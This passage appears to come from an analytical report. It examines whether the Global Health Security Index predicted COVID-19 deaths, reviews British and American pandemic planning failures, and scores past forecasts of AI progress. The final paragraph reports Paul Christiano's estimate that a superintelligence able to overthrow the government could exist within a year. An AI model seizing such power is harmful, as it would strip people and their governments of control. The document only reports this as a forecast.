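| People aged 60 and over | 3 million | 0.5 million |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 33,500 | 9,750 |
| Excess deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| CMR | 0.60 | 2.05 |

Both countries lost 200 people per 100,000, but the younger one did 3.4 times as badly once its age structure is taken into account.

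Before this adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Afterward it was −0.39, so higher scores went with fewer deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues also allowed for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a CMR about 0.21 lower (95% range 0.06 to 0.37), or roughly 12% of the population-weighted average of 1.79.

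They concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. A correlation between countries cannot establish this, since a competent government may both prepare well and respond well, and its preparations may not be the reason fewer people die. The correlation of −0.39 also leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained.

### Different estimates, different results

Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other excess-death estimates, from the WHO and *The Economist*, and the relationship disappeared. After adjusting for income, a five-point higher score was associated with a CMR 0.07 higher in the WHO data and 0.01 higher in *The Economist*'s, neither distinguishable from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

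The three sets of estimates differ most in countries with little data. Where the index score was below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups relied too much on reported deaths, and they cite post-mortem studies in Africa suggesting that official counts missed about nine deaths in ten. This is a reasonable argument for higher estimates, but it does not show that IHME's are right for each country. All three groups fill the gaps by predicting deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts include national wealth or the quality of health care, a model may assign more deaths to low-scoring countries partly because they are poor, which would make the index seem to predict deaths that nobody had counted.

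The age adjustment may also bias the results in the index's favor. Ledesma and colleagues note some evidence that the risk of death rose less steeply with age outside high-income countries. If so, applying American rates to a young, poor country underestimates its expected deaths, which makes its CMR too high. In the invented example, raising the death rate for people under 60 to 1 per 1,000 would reduce the gap between the two countries from 3.4 times to 2.6 times. The researchers got nearly identical results with 21 other reference countries, but all of these were in Europe, North America or Northeast Asia, where detailed data were available.

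Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the GHS Index for their main analysis. That edition appeared almost two years into the pandemic. By then the index's makers had raised the number of questions from 140 to 171, according to the GHS Index website, and had drawn on lessons from COVID-19. The 2021 scores therefore can't show whether experts knew before the pandemic which countries were ready. But the researchers report nearly identical results with the 2019 scores, which largely resolves this problem.

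Several of the eight researchers had ties to the index. Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo had helped lead it, and Bell was one of three who worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Scott Dowell and David Blazes had served on its expert panel and worked for the Gates Foundation, which had helped fund it. The researchers declared no competing interests. These ties do not make the calculations wrong, and the researchers published their unfavorable results. But they wrote that their analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness, which is a strong word for a finding that depends on the choice of estimates.

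### Wealth and islands

Rich countries can afford both better preparations and better hospitals, so the index may partly measure wealth. In the 20 European countries Goldschmidt studied, excess mortality in July 2021 correlated about as strongly with income per person (−0.71) as with the index (−0.69).

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured excess deaths in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. They used only countries with complete monthly death records, so they did not have to estimate uncounted deaths. They expressed excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older populations have more expected deaths each year.

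Across all 59 countries, higher preparedness scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not clearly in later years. The link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group.

For example, suppose ten rich countries score about 58 and have 5% excess mortality, while ten poorer ones score about 47 and have 15%. The score doesn't predict mortality within either group, yet a line drawn through all 20 countries slopes downward. The average scores in Jang and colleagues' two groups were 57.9 and 47.4. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

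This is good evidence that wealth, or something that comes with it, accounts for much of the pooled result, but weaker evidence that preparedness does nothing. Each group has fewer countries and a narrower range of scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and most of the poorest countries lacked the complete records needed for inclusion. In a model of 2021 that included all six categories, higher scores for early detection and risk environment were still associated with fewer deaths.

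Even with good death records, it can be hard to tell what people died of. After subtracting reported COVID-19 deaths, Jang and colleagues found that the typical emerging economy in the sample had about 10% more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the advanced economies had almost no excess deaths. The researchers attribute the difference to disrupted health care, but unreported COVID-19 deaths would produce the same gap.

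Combining islands with other jurisdictions hides some of the relationship between scores and deaths outside the islands, because many small island states have low scores but islands generally had fewer deaths. Researchers compared scores with age-adjusted excess mortality in 49 island and 145 non-island jurisdictions. The correlation was −0.53 for non-islands and −0.17 for islands, and the island figure could easily be chance. But the death estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME leads, so this result does not settle the disagreement with the WHO's figures.

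Islands can control who arrives. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a 2025 study of 193 jurisdictions, reports that age-adjusted excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was 65 per 100,000 on islands and 194 elsewhere. Five jurisdictions that explicitly aimed to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than expected.

The 2019 index gave countries little credit for being able to close their borders. Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, explain that countries lost points if they had restricted trade or travel during an earlier outbreak without international support. Only ten countries lost any, so the rule barely affected the ranking. But it shows that the index's makers had thought about a pandemic in great detail and still treated border closures mainly as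 bad practice. They had reason to, since a country that expects a travel ban may hide an outbreak.

### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues looked for other explanations in 177 countries, using IHME's estimates for January 2020 to September 2021. They examined infections per person separately from the share of infected people who died, since a government might be better at slowing the virus than at treating the sick, or the reverse. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and death rates among the infected for factors such as age, obesity and smoking. They then tested 12 measures of preparedness, including the GHS Index, its categories and the Joint External Evaluation, and found that none had a meaningful relationship with either outcome.

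This appears to contradict Ledesma and colleagues, who also used IHME's data. The difference may be partly because deaths per person equal the infection rate multiplied by the death rate among the infected. If better preparation reduced each rate by 10%, deaths would fall by 19%, and researchers could detect that effect but miss the two smaller ones. The two teams also adjusted for different factors. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the result changes easily, so it deserves only modest confidence.

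Trust had a clearer relationship with infections. Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted", had lower infection rates. Assuming that trust reduces infections, Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world would have had 13% fewer infections (95% range 6% to 18%) if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. With at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, it would have had 40% fewer (24% to 51%).

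A plausible reason is that people who trust officials and their neighbors are more willing to stay at home or get vaccinated when asked. Among countries rich enough to have good access to vaccines, those with higher trust had higher vaccination rates. Trust did not predict the share of infected people who died, which makes sense because trust affects behavior more than medical treatment.

The 40% figure is much less certain than its range suggests. Low trust in other people often goes with inequality and corruption, and the study cannot separate their effects. Some of the surveys date from as late as 2021, so people may have trusted a government more because it had handled the pandemic well. The infection estimates are also rough. The estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111, and the top of that range is possible only if some people caught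 the virus more than once. All the background factors together left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

Rose and colleagues, who included several of the index's creators, reached a similar conclusion about society and government. They compared the 2019 scores with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality. By 500 days after a country's first case, each additional point on a 100-point scale of perceived honesty in government was associated with 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Greater social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths. However, countries that scored better on the index's measures of political stability and security had more excess deaths, which the researchers attribute to better record-keeping in well-governed countries.

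The researchers began with all the index's indicators and kept removing the weakest until about two-thirds of those left were statistically significant. This makes the individual results less reliable, because some of the remaining indicators will look important by chance. The agreement with Bollyky and colleagues is more persuasive, since the two teams used different estimates of deaths and somewhat different measures of society.

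Ledesma and colleagues also found that public confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths after adjusting for income, but they found no such relationship for trust in medical advice. Governments that want people to follow their guidance in the next pandemic therefore have some reason to work on their credibility, though nobody has shown that efforts to raise trust would have reduced COVID-19 deaths.

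### What remains of the paradox

The claim that better-prepared countries suffered more comes mostly from how deaths were measured. Its clearest support came from reported deaths in the first half of 2020. When the comparison uses excess mortality and adjusts for age, none of the three sets of estimates shows a clear link between a higher overall score and more deaths. It is still unclear whether higher scores went with fewer deaths, largely because nobody knows how many people died in countries with poor records.

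The United States had the highest score in the index, yet Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries in their study had a lower CMR. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest. The United States records deaths well and the CMR adjusts for age structure, so measurement does not explain the result. The researchers blame differing policies among the states, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

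Rose and colleagues defend the index as an inventory of what a country can use in an emergency, not a forecast of how well it will use it. They compare it to checking whether a building has working fire alarms, which are worth having even if the occupants ignore them. This is a fair reason to measure what countries have, but a weaker one for ranking them. Cameron and colleagues said in 2019 that they gave priority to "functional, tested, proven capabilities", and many readers would take a high score on that basis to mean that a country could control an outbreak. Readers also could not tell from the score whether a government's plans suited the disease that came. British planners, for example, had mainly expected influenza.

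The index contained a hint of trouble in the United States. Risk environment was the only category in which higher scores went with fewer deaths in all three sets of estimates, and the country ranked much lower in it than overall, coming 30th among the 57 high-income countries in 2021. But without hindsight, a reader in 2019 had no obvious reason to give this category more weight than laboratories or emergency plans, which the makers had also seen as good reasons for confidence.

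The GHS Index's makers never turned its 2019 scores into predicted death rates. Critics and defenders could therefore choose the countries, dates and measure of deaths after they knew much of the outcome, and those choices largely determined what they found. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners launched a separate index for Africa, according to the GHS Index website. If they published the outcomes they expected from its scores, and the data they would use to check them, before the next large outbreak, other researchers could test more strictly how well the scores predict those outcomes.

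## Pandemic planning in Britain and the United States before 2020

The United States and Britain, the top two countries in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, had each rehearsed a pandemic in the few years before COVID-19. Officials in both countries documented serious weaknesses, most of which remained when the virus arrived. Both governments had considered the possibility of a pandemic, but their planners had prepared for a particular kind.

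Far more is known about Britain's preparations than about those of the United States. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, publishes its findings in stages. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), its report on the country's readiness, drew on more than 200 witness statements and 18,000 documents. The United States has had no comparable inquiry, only narrower reviews by agencies and congressional committees.

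### Planning for influenza

British officials based their national risk assessments on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each a single illustration of how bad a danger could get. They had two for infectious disease, one far larger in scale than the other.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new infectious disease | People ill with the new disease |
|---|---|---|---|
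| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, the official count of British deaths involving COVID-19 had passed 225,000, more than a thousand times the 2019 planning figure for deaths from a new disease.

The low figure came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that another outbreak of that kind was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still used SARS as its only model, and officials left out the experts' uncertainty when they turned the advice into a number.

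Influenza deserved most of the attention because it had caused every respiratory pandemic since 1918. Hallett accepts that it is still the largest predictable threat from disease, but she objects that nobody wrote a scenario for a different virus that spread as widely. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, testified that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many scenarios. That constraint was real, but one more pandemic scenario would have added only modestly to their work.

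Britain's national influenza strategy, published in 2011 and never updated, assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of the sick would die. In a population of 67 million, that is up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy held that a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, so it told planners to prepare to "cope with" as many as 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, called this a "flawed doctrine" and a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in saying so, since he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic. But Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He said officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, though he also thought it sensible to plan for what to do if that failed.

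The assumption that a pandemic could not be contained was more reasonable for influenza than for other diseases. People usually pass influenza on within two or three days of catching it, often before they feel ill, so contact tracers can rarely keep up. SARS patients were most infectious after they had become seriously ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. British planners expected basic contact tracing to control a new disease like SARS, but their scenarios made no allowance for countermeasures against influenza. COVID-19 also spread before people had symptoms, but it took longer than influenza to pass from one person to the next, so tracers had a better chance of keeping up. Planners had no scenario for a disease that could cause a pandemic but spread slowly enough for countermeasures to work.

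Officials reassured themselves that a country "ready for flu" was ready for anything. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans written by two health agencies, and she is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Prime Minister David Cameron that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". His 2013 letter also recommended that Cameron approve the assessment, which may have made the criticism easy to overlook.

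### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 British health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS. This coronavirus disease, first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012, is deadlier than COVID-19. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether to use hotels for it.

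The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. According to Hallett, the department never assigned them to anyone. Officials completed some, but not the South Korean paper or the work on quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to carry out much of the response, did not learn of the exercise until 2022. People had imagined nearly the right danger and asked nearly the right questions, but the warning was lost because no one was responsible for answering them.

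In Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population. They concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. Because the exercise began in the seventh week, nobody could practice stopping the virus early. Completing all 22 lessons would therefore have done more to help hospitals and care homes than to help trace infections.

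In February 2017 a committee of ministers under Prime Minister Theresa May discussed pandemic influenza and agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and taking "more radical measures" to control transmission. The minutes do not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus. The new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to carry the work forward, but its April work plan left out all three ideas.

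The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that preparing for Brexit had made the government "match fit", partly because it had recruited about 15,000 more staff. Hallett acknowledges some benefits, but points out that the pandemic work would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Brexit. Competing priorities are a better explanation for the unfinished plans for hospital capacity than for the missing paper on South Korea, which one official could probably have written in a few weeks.

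One lesson from Cygnus did change policy. During the exercise, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for making such decisions.

### Groupthink as a diagnosis

Hallett concluded that groupthink had often undermined the advice ministers received. Nine witnesses and a professional institute at least partly blamed it. Two others, Jenny Harries of the UK Health Security Agency and the historian Claas Kirchhelle, rejected the idea. Hallett identified three shared but mistaken beliefs: that the country was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that measures to slow a virus needed little study in advance.

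Hallett uses "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did, to describe people who think about the same things in the same way, and she concedes that the word alone only describes an outcome. She did find that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, but some of the dissent she documents was open and reached senior people. Walport wrote to the prime minister, and officials discussed quarantine at Exercise Alice. Experts in other Western countries also ranked influenza first, which suggests a shared scientific judgment more than pressure within a British committee.

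Her summary is that either no one had thought about these questions or no one could get enough people to act. The evidence contains examples of both. Officials had considered quarantine and contact tracing, at least for small outbreaks, but had not followed up. Nobody seems to have planned for a national lockdown, however. British planners had imagined hundreds of thousands of deaths, but not what a government might do to avoid them. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, testified that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying home for months.

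Cameron, Hunt and Osborne were among those who blamed groupthink. This explanation suits politicians who ran the system, because it spreads responsibility widely. Hallett mostly blamed the leaders of the organizations in charge of preparedness.

### The first months of 2020

In her *Module 2 Report* of November 2025, Hallett described the response of the United Kingdom's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". By then scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread abroad and was causing much more serious illness in China than official figures showed. The governments failed to grasp the urgency, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was ready. Hancock, for example, had been reassured that a board was dealing with the lessons of Cygnus, although the board went a year without meeting while he was health secretary.

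Hallett also stated that a lockdown one week before March 23 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This matches the result of a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths with the actual timing and 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier. The 95% range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown might have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

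The effect of locking down a week earlier depends heavily on how fast infections were growing in the week before the lockdown. If they were doubling every three and a half days, an earlier lockdown would have started with about a quarter as many infections. If they were doubling every seven days, it would have started with half as many, and if growth had already stopped, the difference would have been much smaller. The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the Imperial model in 2021 and relaxed some of its assumptions. They found that infections had probably begun to fall some days before the lockdown, and concluded that the model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates.

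Their criticism makes the 23,000 figure doubtful, but it does not show that the government was right to wait. If the milder restrictions announced on March 16 were already working, introducing them earlier should also have saved lives. Hallett argues that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. The estimate also ends on July 1, 2020, and some people who escaped infection in the spring would have caught the virus in the winter, before they could get a vaccine.

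### The United States

American planners had avoided part of Britain's mistake. Since 2007, federal guidance had recommended closing schools and reducing contact between people to slow a severe influenza pandemic, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated that guidance in 2017. A belief that nothing could slow the spread therefore does not explain the American failure.

From January to August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, travelers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and it made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Officials from federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals took part. They found that nobody was sure which agency was in charge, that the department had neither the money nor clear legal authority to lead, and that American factories could not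 make enough protective equipment. States also disagreed about closing schools.

In March 2020, The New York Times published details from a draft report on the exercise. The draft dated from October 2019, about three months before the first American case. The health department knew of the warning because it had run the exercise, but it could not provide new money or authority without Congress and the White House. Even a prompt response would have left little time to increase mask production.

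The White House had an earlier document better suited to the coming pandemic. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, National Security Council staff under President Barack Obama completed a 69-page playbook for responding to dangerous new diseases. It named coronaviruses among the threats and listed questions for officials to ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment. Dan Diamond and Nahal Toosi reported in Politico in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it. An official told them the playbook was dated and newer plans had replaced it.

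In January 2017, Obama's officials took their successors through a pandemic scenario, but about two-thirds of the Trump representatives who attended had left the administration by March 2020, according to another Politico report. In 2018 the National Security Council merged its global health security office into a larger one. Critics said this removed the people responsible for raising the alarm, while officials who defended the merger said the work continued.

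It is hard to say how much difference the playbook would have made. It listed questions for officials to ask about supplies, but the federal government had never replaced most of the respirator masks it released from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Testing was one of the worst early failures. In February 2020 the CDC sent state laboratories a faulty test, and federal rules slowed other laboratories that wanted to use their own. In 2023 the health department's inspector general traced the faulty test to weak internal controls at the CDC. An influenza exercise was unlikely to reveal these testing problems, because American laboratories already tested for influenza routinely.

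Other official reviews found older weaknesses. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the health department's leadership of emergencies to its list of high-risk programs. It had made 115 recommendations on the subject since 2007, some of them during the pandemic, and 72 were still open. In *Historically Unprepared*, published in December 2022, Democratic staff on a Senate committee blamed both years of underfunding and the early response. A Republican-led House subcommittee devoted much of its final report, published in December 2024, to the origin of the virus and the harm done by restrictions. Each review is useful on particular points, but no bipartisan commission has traced what happened to the warnings, as the 9/11 Commission did for the 2001 attacks.

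### Countries that had experienced SARS or MERS

South Korea's MERS outbreak of 2015 infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then added hospital isolation rooms, built a network of public and private laboratories, and changed the law so it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. According to Reuters, South Korean disease experts rehearsed an outbreak on December 17, 2019, in which a family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first COVID-19 cases within about a day of each other in January 2020. South Korean officials met with test manufacturers a week later and approved the first commercial test in early February.

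Taiwan had set up a permanent command center after SARS. When COVID-19 appeared, it restricted travel early, expanded testing and quarantined people who might have been exposed. It recorded seven deaths from the disease in 2020. Hallett heard that one of the most striking differences from Britain was East Asian officials' belief that they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure.

Experience of SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response to COVID-19. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and had planned for influenza, but in March 2020 it switched to eliminating the virus and had very few deaths that year. Canada had 44 deaths from SARS in 2003 and created a national public health agency in response, but its auditor general found in 2021 that the agency was not adequately prepared for COVID-19. Geography also explains some of the success of New Zealand and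 Taiwan, which are islands, and of South Korea, whose only land border is closed.

Experience of an outbreak probably helps most when a government changes its laws, laboratories and budgets while people still remember it. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, but a 2003 exercise, Shipshape, still pointed to the importance of contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment. The 2009 influenza pandemic then turned out to be mild, which Hallett believes gave British governments a false sense of security. People in the near-miss experiments similarly tended to relax after escaping harm.

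### Outside red teams

Hallett recommended that each of the four governments use red teams from outside government and the Civil Service to challenge its emergency plans. Her own evidence gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Expert groups somewhat like red teams had already helped with the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, yet the small outbreak remained the only scenario for a new disease. At least one of these groups had little say in what it examined, and an outside team that can review only the scenarios officials give it may never ask about those they left out.

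In its January 2025 response, the British government agreed that red teams were effective but did not commit to bringing them in from outside, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that the government accepted the need for independent challenge, "including the use of so-called red teams", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Red teams made up of civil servants would satisfy that general principle but not Hallett's recommendation.

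The inquiry chair wrote to all four governments in March 2025, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since logged updates from each. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on regular preparedness reports as closed, but not the one on red teams. According to the Scottish Government's January 2026 progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), Scotland had promised to finish examining the potential for red teams by July 2025. In its July 2026 update, the Scottish Government reported "strong progress" on the recommendations as a whole.

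Other changes have been more concrete. The 2022 risk assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, and in autumn 2025 Britain held a large national exercise, Pegasus, based on an enterovirus instead of influenza. In March 2026 ministers promised to track their response to Hallett's second report on a public dashboard, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Officials had also tracked progress on the lessons of Cygnus in a table, but that did not get the unfinished work done. A dashboard could show that a government has set up a red team, but outsiders would need to see the team's objections and what officials did about them to judge whether it matters.

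## Scored forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasts have been more precise than the GHS Index, which never turned its scores into predicted deaths. Since 2022, several groups have recorded probabilities and dates for particular advances, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Hindsight bias cannot change a probability recorded beforehand, but it can still influence which forecasts people choose to score.

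Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Judging whether that was a failure of imagination requires knowing how many forecasts missed, how closely the misses were related, and what evidence the forecasters had at the time.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews it. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have proven records of predicting events, and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

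Four of these concerned tests of AI. One asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
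|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may have come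 from optimism about their own subjects.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur. Expecting little change worked badly for AI, although it works well in most subjects and did so for the British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year that war was coming.

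A forecasting tournament cannot test for dangers nobody has thought of, because somebody has to write the questions. The superforecasters had read about the possibility of an AI winning an olympiad gold medal and could discuss it with AI experts before they gave it a 2.3% chance. If this was a failure of imagination, it was a failure to take the possibility seriously enough.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

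In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

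| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
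| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He had not expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that its readers considered extreme when it appeared in April 2025, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

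The largest error concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

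Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Todd may also have been too optimistic about revenue, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He chose which forecasts to discuss and was partly defending an earlier article that critics had dismissed as hype. But he reported his own misses in detail, and anyone can check the main figures.

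### How to tell bias from bad luck

When an event that a forecaster gave a 3% chance happens, it is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill if they have made many such forecasts. If someone correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 3% chance, about three of them should happen, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Afterward, people remember the surprise and forget the other 97 or so forecasts, which nobody had reason to mention.

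Many misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Suppose a forecaster predicts a middle value for each of 20 measures of progress, with the result equally likely to fall above or below it. If the forecaster is unbiased and the measures are unrelated, 17 or more results will exceed the forecasts about once in 780 attempts. An observer who saw this could reasonably conclude that the forecaster had underestimated progress.

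The misses are much weaker evidence of bias if they share a cause. Suppose the 20 measures depend on four independent developments, each of which moves five measures together. If all four go faster than expected, all 20 results will beat the forecasts. An unbiased forecaster has a one-in-16 chance of this happening, so the 20 misses would be no stronger evidence of bias than four independent ones.

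If the four AI achievements in the tournament were unrelated and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000. But better language models would probably raise all the scores at once. In the extreme case, an olympiad medal would always come with the other three achievements, and the chance of all four would be the chance of the medal, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%, or one in 43. The experts' probabilities give one in 500 and one in 12. The right figure for each group lies between its two extremes, so the results are reasonable evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

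Todd's examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same model improvements help with both math and programming. Revenue is somewhat more independent, since it also depends on what customers will pay. Together, the two reviews make a persuasive case that forecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2026, but the same acceleration in progress probably caused many of their errors.

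Forecasters can reason well from misleading evidence and still show a clear bias, so the bias does not prove that they failed to imagine something. Todd's account of his own errors includes an example of this, as well as a plain mistake. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the forecasts turned out too low.

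Todd's other error was to expect test scores to rise by equal steps. Low scores tended to multiply instead, so a rise from 2% to 4% represented about as much improvement as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expected another two-point rise would predict 12% after seeing 10%, which is far too low. Todd could have seen this pattern in earlier tests. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

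### Experts who changed their minds

In March, Ajeya Cotra revised a forecast she had made in January (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She works at METR, which measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In January the best model succeeded about half the time at software tasks of about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, so she raised her forecast to more than 100. However, the February measurement had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she made the revision ten months before either forecast was due. The revision shows that she was surprised, but the January forecast can't yet be scored as a miss.

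A larger round of revisions came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They wrote that the model had been wrong, and all of them now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

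The change of mood reached the defense press, where Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, assuming no slowdown. Nobody can score that forecast until late 2027, and even then a single result will be weak evidence of whether one in three was the right number.

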